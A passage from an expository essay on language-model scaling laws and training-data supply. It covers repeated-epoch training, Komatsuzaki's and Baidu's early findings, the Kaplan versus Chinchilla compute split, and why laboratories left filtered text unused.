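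A laboratory that ran out of new text could still improve its models by keeping the dataset fixed and making the models larger, which is roughly what the 2020 scaling law had recommended for a different reason. Researchers at Epoch AI estimate, using the Chinchilla formula, that this would eventually bring as much improvement as another hundredfold increase in compute balanced between model size and data. The gains would then level off.

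### Training on the same text again

Training on the same text repeatedly is the easiest way to stretch a limited supply. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) measured the value of repetition in more than 400 training runs, with models from 10 million to 8.7 billion parameters and up to 1,500 epochs.

They kept the form of the Chinchilla formula but replaced the number of tokens processed with an effective number, $D'$. If a model makes one pass through $U$ distinct tokens and then repeats them $R$ times,

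$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right).$$

The idea is that each further repetition of a passage is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before. The constant $R^{*}$ sets how fast the value decays, and the fit put it at about 15. The formula then gives these values:

| Epochs | Tokens processed, as a multiple of $U$ | Worth in new text, as a multiple of $U$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
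| 2 | 2 | 1.97 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 8 | 6.6 |
| 16 | 16 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 40 | 14.9 |
| No limit | No limit | 16 |

Up to four epochs, repeated text is nearly as good as new text. The largest model tested had a final loss only 0.5 per cent higher when trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens than when trained for one epoch on 178 billion. By 16 epochs returns diminish quickly, and no amount of repetition can make a dataset worth more than new text 16 times its size.

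By this formula, two passes through OpenAI's whole collection would have been worth about 980 billion new tokens, enough for GPT-3's compute budget without collecting more text. Five passes through Microsoft and Nvidia's smaller collection would have been worth 1.5 trillion, nearly the optimal number of tokens for their run.

Earlier work, cited by Penedo and colleagues in the RefinedWeb paper, suggested that repetition does more damage as models grow, and that at 175 billion parameters even a few duplicates might hurt disproportionately. This may be compatible with what Muennighoff and colleagues found, because they repeated the whole dataset evenly, whereas some earlier experiments repeated only part of it. Still, the largest model Muennighoff and colleagues trained was a twentieth of GPT-3's size. Nobody at OpenAI in 2020 could have known that two or three passes over the data would be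 safe, and most large language models at the time were trained for only one.

Muennighoff and colleagues also found that when a laboratory reuses text, it should increase the number of epochs slightly faster than the number of parameters as compute grows. In a test with 25 billion distinct tokens and $9.3\times 10^{21}$ FLOPs, a model with 27 per cent fewer parameters than the Chinchilla law recommends, trained for more epochs, reached a lower loss than a model of the recommended size. They also found that adding computer code to the training text could double the effective number of tokens, even for tests of ordinary language.

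### When compute is plentiful and text is scarce

The formula wrongly implies that more epochs never raise the loss. The loss can start to rise again as the model overfits, and Muennighoff and colleagues left most such runs out of their fit. They expected that suitable regularisation (techniques that discourage overfitting) could prevent this.

Kim and colleagues tested roughly this at Stanford two years later. They allowed themselves only 200 million tokens of web text and as much compute as they liked. With standard settings, too many epochs made a 300-million-parameter model worse, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The remedy was much stronger *weight decay*, which pulls every parameter towards zero during training. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With it, the loss fell steadily as the model grew:

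$$L(N) = \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}} + 3.43,$$

where $N$ is in billions of parameters. The constant 3.43 is the loss that an infinitely large model would reach on this text. Even with careful tuning, the best models made only 8 to 16 passes through the data.

They then improved on one very large model by training several 300-million-parameter models separately and averaging their predictions. This lowered the limit to 3.34, and to 3.27 after they retuned the individual models to overfit slightly more. Each model apparently learns somewhat different things from the same text. Using larger models in larger groups gave a limit that the standard recipe would have needed 5.17 times as much text to match. Running a large group of models takes a lot of computation, but they trained a single 300-million-parameter model to imitate a group of eight and kept 83 per cent of the benefit.

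If that factor of five held for large runs, it would stretch the text supply as much as the switch from curated sources to filtered web pages did. The evidence is an extrapolation from very small datasets, 5,000 times smaller than the trillion tokens that suited GPT-3's compute budget. The method also uses a lot of compute. Training one model with 1.4 billion parameters for eight epochs on 200 million tokens takes over 1,000 times the compute of the Chinchilla-optimal model for the same text, and the extrapolated limits are for infinitely many such models. OpenAI had the opposite problem in 2020, with more text than it had the compute to use well.

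## What researchers wrote about text supply before the revision

DeepMind and Google left filtered text unused in 2020 and 2021. Papers and talks from before March 2022 give some of the reasons. The researchers broadly agreed that text was plentiful, but they disagreed about how much of it was fit for training and how much a laboratory would gain from using more.

### Plentiful text of doubtful quality

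*A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) describes the belief that more text helps as long recognised, and cites language-processing work going back to 2001.

By 2019 researchers assumed there was enough text to train on. Komatsuzaki (2019), in *One Epoch Is All You Need*, argued that WebText, the 40-gigabyte collection OpenAI had built for GPT-2, would be easy to enlarge because the internet had so many pages. Kaplan and colleagues wrote in the introduction to their 2020 study that the world's text provides "a wealth of data". A few months later, Brown and colleagues judged Common Crawl large enough to train GPT-3 without repeating any text.

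Quality was a more serious worry. Komatsuzaki cited a 2018 paper by Trinh and Le and put the share of corrupt pages in Common Crawl at well over half, so training on the raw archive would waste most of the compute. He treated this as a problem engineers could solve. He suggested supplementing WebText's requirement of at least 3 karma on Reddit with looser tests, such as whether a page had human visitors, whether its word frequencies looked normal, and whether a language model found it unusually easy or hard to predict. If such tests could cut the corrupt share to a tenth, he thought the remaining waste would be negligible. He also proposed measuring how much junk a model can tolerate.

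Brown and colleagues were more cautious. They found that lightly filtered versions of Common Crawl tended to be worse than curated collections, so they filtered strictly and sampled the best sources more than once. They wrote that they accepted "a small amount of overfitting in exchange for higher quality training data". They evidently thought that training on Wikipedia a third time was more useful than adding new filtered web pages.

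### Why OpenAI put size first

Kaplan and colleagues wrote in their closing discussion that "big models may be more important than big data." They then recommended research into splitting large models across many machines, but did not call for similar work on building larger datasets.

Researchers reasoned that larger models need fewer tokens to reach a given loss, which is true and which the Chinchilla formula also implies. But each token takes more compute to process in a larger model, so needing fewer tokens doesn't determine how to divide compute between model size and training text. They based that division on measured exponents that were wrong.

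The recommendation also made sense as a correction to the practice of the time. Kaplan and colleagues observed that researchers typically trained smaller models for longer than was efficient, because of hardware constraints. This table combines Komatsuzaki's estimates for two earlier models with a calculation for a third:

| Model | Tokens processed per parameter |
|---|---|
| BERT (2018) | 340 |
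| GPT-2 (2019) | 106, or 530 if OpenAI made 100 passes instead of 20 |
| RoBERTa-Large (2019) | about 5,700 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 1.7 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 20 |

Brown and colleagues noted that RoBERTa-Large, a Facebook model with 355 million parameters, had used about 50 petaflop/s-days of compute to train, roughly the same as their own model with 3 billion parameters. By the $6ND$ shortcut, RoBERTa-Large must have processed about 2 trillion tokens, more than Chinchilla later would. OpenAI's statement that it trained on "many fewer tokens than is typical" therefore described a real change from usual practice.

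By the Chinchilla ratio, GPT-2 was trained on at least five times the best number of tokens for its size, and GPT-3 on one-twelfth of it. Laboratories that followed the 2020 law were right to reduce the number of tokens per parameter, but they reduced it far too much. The comparison is loose because most of the earlier models' tokens were repeats, and BERT and RoBERTa were trained to fill in missing words rather than predict the next one.

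Researchers were also arguing at the time about whether to scale at all. Doubling the size of the best model had recently added only 1.5 points on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word. Some researchers took this to mean that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". Brown and colleagues quoted them and answered with GPT-3's score of 76 per cent, 8 points above the previous best. Both sides treated hardware and data as parts of one programme, so their dispute drew little attention to how to balance the two.

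There was a hint about the value of text in the GPT-3 paper itself. Brown and colleagues compared their model with RAG, a system that looks up passages in 21 million documents before it answers:

| Test | RAG | GPT-3, given examples |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 44.5 | 29.9 |
| WebQuestions | 45.5 | 41.5 |
| TriviaQA | 68.0 | 71.2 |

RAG did better than GPT-3 on two of the three tests of factual knowledge with a far smaller language model. This is weak evidence about training, because RAG retrieves documents when it answers and its developers had also trained it on the question sets. Brown and colleagues found that TriviaQA scores rose smoothly with the size of their models, and suggested that a model's capacity translates directly into knowledge. But all their models had processed the same amount of text, so the trend does not show what more text would do. Chinchilla, with 40 per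 cent of GPT-3's parameters, later scored slightly higher than GPT-3 on both Natural Questions and TriviaQA.

### Baidu's evidence that data should grow faster than models

The clearest published result on the other side came two years before OpenAI's study. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu measured how accuracy improves with data in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. The work took about 50 years of GPU time.

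For language, they cut a collection of a billion words into portions of 0.1 to 40 per cent. They trained models of many sizes on each portion and kept the one that best predicted unseen text. The loss fell as $D^{-0.066}$, where $D$ is the amount of text, so lowering the loss by 10 per cent takes about five times as much text. They concluded that language models would need "significantly more data to significantly improve accuracy". *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019) extended these curves to estimate how much data each field would need to reach a desirable level of accuracy, and found that language needed the most.

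Hestness and colleagues also reported that the best model size grew with the amount of training text, $D$, as $D^{0.69}$ for two-layer models and $D^{0.78}$ for four-layer models. At those rates, doubling the parameters requires 2.4 to 2.7 times as much text. The overfitting rule in the 2020 study requires only 1.7 times as much.

Kaplan and colleagues pointed out this conflict in their review of earlier work but didn't try to explain it. It probably arose partly because the two groups measured different things. Hestness and colleagues at Baidu used no dropout and looked for the best model size for each portion of text. Kaplan's group at OpenAI used some dropout and asked how much text a model needs to keep the overfitting penalty below a threshold. The networks also differed. The Baidu group used recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one word at a time.

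The Baidu exponents imply a rule for dividing compute between model size and text. If the number of passes over the text stays fixed, compute grows in proportion to model size times the amount of text, or as $D^{1.69}$ for the two-layer models. Text then grows as $C^{1/1.69}$, or $C^{0.59}$, and model size as $C^{0.41}$. Both exponents are closer to the Chinchilla law's 0.5 than those of the 2020 law, which were 0.27 for text and 0.73 for model size.

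Nobody at Baidu drew that conclusion in the paper, and their experiments would have given it little support. As Komatsuzaki later objected, the Baidu team let compute rise along with the data and never tested a smaller model against a larger one using equal compute. A reader in 2020 could have learned from their work that better models would need much more text, but not that a laboratory with GPT-3's budget should build a smaller model. Hestness and colleagues also reported that on their largest datasets they had run short of compute, not text.

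### Komatsuzaki's constant ratio

In a June 2019 paper, Komatsuzaki considered how models compare when trained with equal compute. He was then a mathematician at the Georgia Institute of Technology with a single graphics processor for his experiments. He argued that developers were wasting compute by training on the same text tens or hundreds of times when they could easily collect more.

To test this, he trained a Transformer with 45 million parameters twice, each time on about 450 million tokens. One run made ten passes through 45 million tokens, and the other made a single pass through ten times as much text. Both ran for 65,000 steps and used the same compute. The single-pass run reached the ten-pass run's best loss after 20,000 steps, a speed-up of 3.3 times. Adding dropout to the single-pass run only slowed its training.

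He then asked whether a different model size would make better use of the same compute. He trained models of three sizes and adjusted their loss curves for the cost of each step. The smallest was the best choice for short runs, the middle one for runs of medium length and the largest for long ones. The range of ratios that suited all three was 1.8 to 11.5 tokens per parameter. He took the geometric mean, about 4.6, and rounded it to 5. These are the savings he reported:

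| Original parameters | Speed-up from fresh text | Speed-up after also adjusting the size |
|---|---|---|
| 18 million | 1.9 times | 5.1 times |
| 45 million | 3.3 times | 3.3 times |
| 128 million | 3.3 times | 4.3 times |

His rule keeps the ratio of training tokens to parameters constant. He noted that the best model size grows in proportion to the length of the run, so total compute grows with the square of model size. Parameters and tokens should therefore each grow as $C^{0.5}$, where $C$ is compute. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper gave the same scaling law nearly three years later, with 20 tokens per parameter instead of 5.

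With the rule of 5 tokens per parameter, OpenAI could have trained a better model than GPT-3 using the same compute. The rule gives $C = 30N^2$, so GPT-3's compute suits a model of about 102 billion parameters trained on 510 billion tokens. OpenAI had collected 499 billion. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, such a model would have used about 1.2 times the minimum compute needed to reach its loss, compared with 1.6 times for GPT-3. It would have closed about 70 per cent of the gap in loss between GPT-3 and the best model for that compute budget.

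But a reader in 2019 would have taken a different message from the paper, which recommended a larger model than GPT-2, trained for a shorter run on more distinct text. GPT-2 was trained on 106 tokens per parameter, far above Komatsuzaki's ratio. For the same compute, his rule gives a model 4.6 times as large, trained on 4.6 times fewer tokens. That model would process about 35 billion tokens, all different, whereas GPT-2 went through roughly 8 billion tokens at least 20 times. Komatsuzaki therefore agreed with OpenAI on model size.

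Kaplan and colleagues cited Komatsuzaki's paper and noted "some parallels" with their own findings on how to divide compute. The disagreement would have been hard to notice at the sizes they could test. Their recommended ratio of tokens to parameters falls as models grow, and it reaches Komatsuzaki's figure of 5 at between 8 and 22 billion parameters, depending on which of their two formulas for tokens one uses. Their 2020 law requires less text than his rule only above that size.

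There were also good reasons not to base an expensive training run on his number. GPT-3 used roughly a million times as much compute as his largest run. His text consisted of separate sentences from news articles, and he tested only three model sizes, which is too few to establish a trend. The constant ratio was close to an assumption, although it turned out to be a good one.

Later measurements make his ratio of 5 tokens per parameter look somewhat low. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports 10 to 12, still below DeepMind's 20, on two collections of filtered web text, with no clear change as compute increased.

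Komatsuzaki's advice never to repeat text has needed more qualification. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) gave models of seven sizes, from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters, 2.5 distinct tokens per parameter and trained them for up to 12 passes. On Common Crawl the loss was lowest after about four passes, and 12 passes still gave a lower loss than one. On computer code the loss was lowest after about three passes, and 12 gave a higher loss than one. These runs did not hold compute fixed, so they don't contradict his finding that fresh text is better for the same compute. But they suggest that a laboratory with spare compute and too little text had no reason to stop after one pass. OpenAI's collection held 2.9 tokens for each of GPT-3's parameters, close to the 2.5 in this experiment.

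### Sam Altman's remarks about GPT-4

The papers can't show what laboratories had worked out privately. One possible clue comes from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who answered questions in the second half of 2021 at an online meetup of about 250 people, most of them from the discussion site LessWrong. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI*, he expected GPT-4 to be not much larger than GPT-3 but to need significantly more compute. He also thought many people would be surprised by how much AI could improve without more parameters.

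If he did say this, his remark suggests a ratio of training tokens to parameters close to Chinchilla's, several months before DeepMind published it. Since $C \approx 6ND$, a model that stays the same size can use more compute in training only by processing more tokens. Ten times GPT-3's compute at 175 billion parameters would mean 3 trillion tokens, or 17 per parameter.

The evidence is weak, though. The Decoder relied on an attendee's written summary, and there was no recording. The summary was taken down at Altman's request because he had wanted a more private conversation, and other attendees disputed its accuracy. According to the summary, Altman also described GPT-4 as a text-only model, but the GPT-4 that OpenAI released in 2023 could take images as input, so either the plan changed or the summary was wrong.

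Altman gave no figure for the extra compute, and the factor of ten above is only an illustration. He reportedly expected progress to come mainly from better data, better algorithms and more precise fine-tuning. Better data need not mean more data, and a longer training run could have repeated the same text.

Andrew Feldman, who runs the chip company Cerebras, told *Wired* that he had learned from OpenAI that GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters, nearly 600 times as many as GPT-3. At the meetup, Altman reportedly said that OpenAI was not aiming for that many. Altman's remarks suggest at most that some people at OpenAI had lost interest in size for its own sake by late 2021. They don't show that anyone there had calculated how much another trillion tokens would help.

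### Three explanations for the unused text

One explanation is that laboratories knew they had unused text but undervalued it. This fits OpenAI's account very well, since its researchers had text to spare and cited their own scaling law as the reason for training on fewer tokens. It also fits DeepMind, which already had the text for Chinchilla when it trained Gopher.

The main problem with this explanation is that contrary evidence had been published and OpenAI had read it, since Kaplan and colleagues cited both the Baidu study and Komatsuzaki's paper. But the first didn't address fixed compute and the second recommended larger models than people were then building, so neither was a clear warning against GPT-3. OpenAI's own experiments were also far larger than Komatsuzaki's, so it was reasonable to prefer them, even though his rule turned out to be the better guide.

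Alternatively, researchers may have thought the remaining text was too poor to use. That would explain the strict filters and the repeated passes through Wikipedia, and it agrees with what Brown and colleagues wrote about lightly filtered web pages. The GLaM team at Google had experimental evidence for the same view.

Doubts about quality explain why laboratories discarded so much text, but not why OpenAI and DeepMind also left so much filtered text unused, or why models became so large. A laboratory that believed good text was scarce could still have trained a smaller model on several passes through what it had. The 2020 scaling law gave laboratories a reason to prefer a larger model.

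The remaining explanation, that nobody needed the text at the compute budgets of the time, is mostly right for the years before GPT-3. By Komatsuzaki's lower estimate, GPT-2 processed about 160 billion tokens, while the Chinchilla ratio gives about 70 billion for the same compute. In the 2020 study, a standard run of the largest model processed 131 billion tokens, about twice the best number for its compute. Neither run would have gained from processing more tokens at the same compute, although both would have done better with fresh text in place of repeats. A researcher working at that scale could know that the web was enormous and still correctly conclude that more training tokens were not the priority.

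This is no longer true of GPT-3, whose compute budget suited a trillion tokens, and it is even less true of Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG. It also doesn't excuse the forecasts, because Kaplan and colleagues looked well beyond the budgets they had. They expected their laws to break down at a trillion parameters and very roughly a trillion tokens. For a model of that size, the Chinchilla law calls for 21 trillion tokens.
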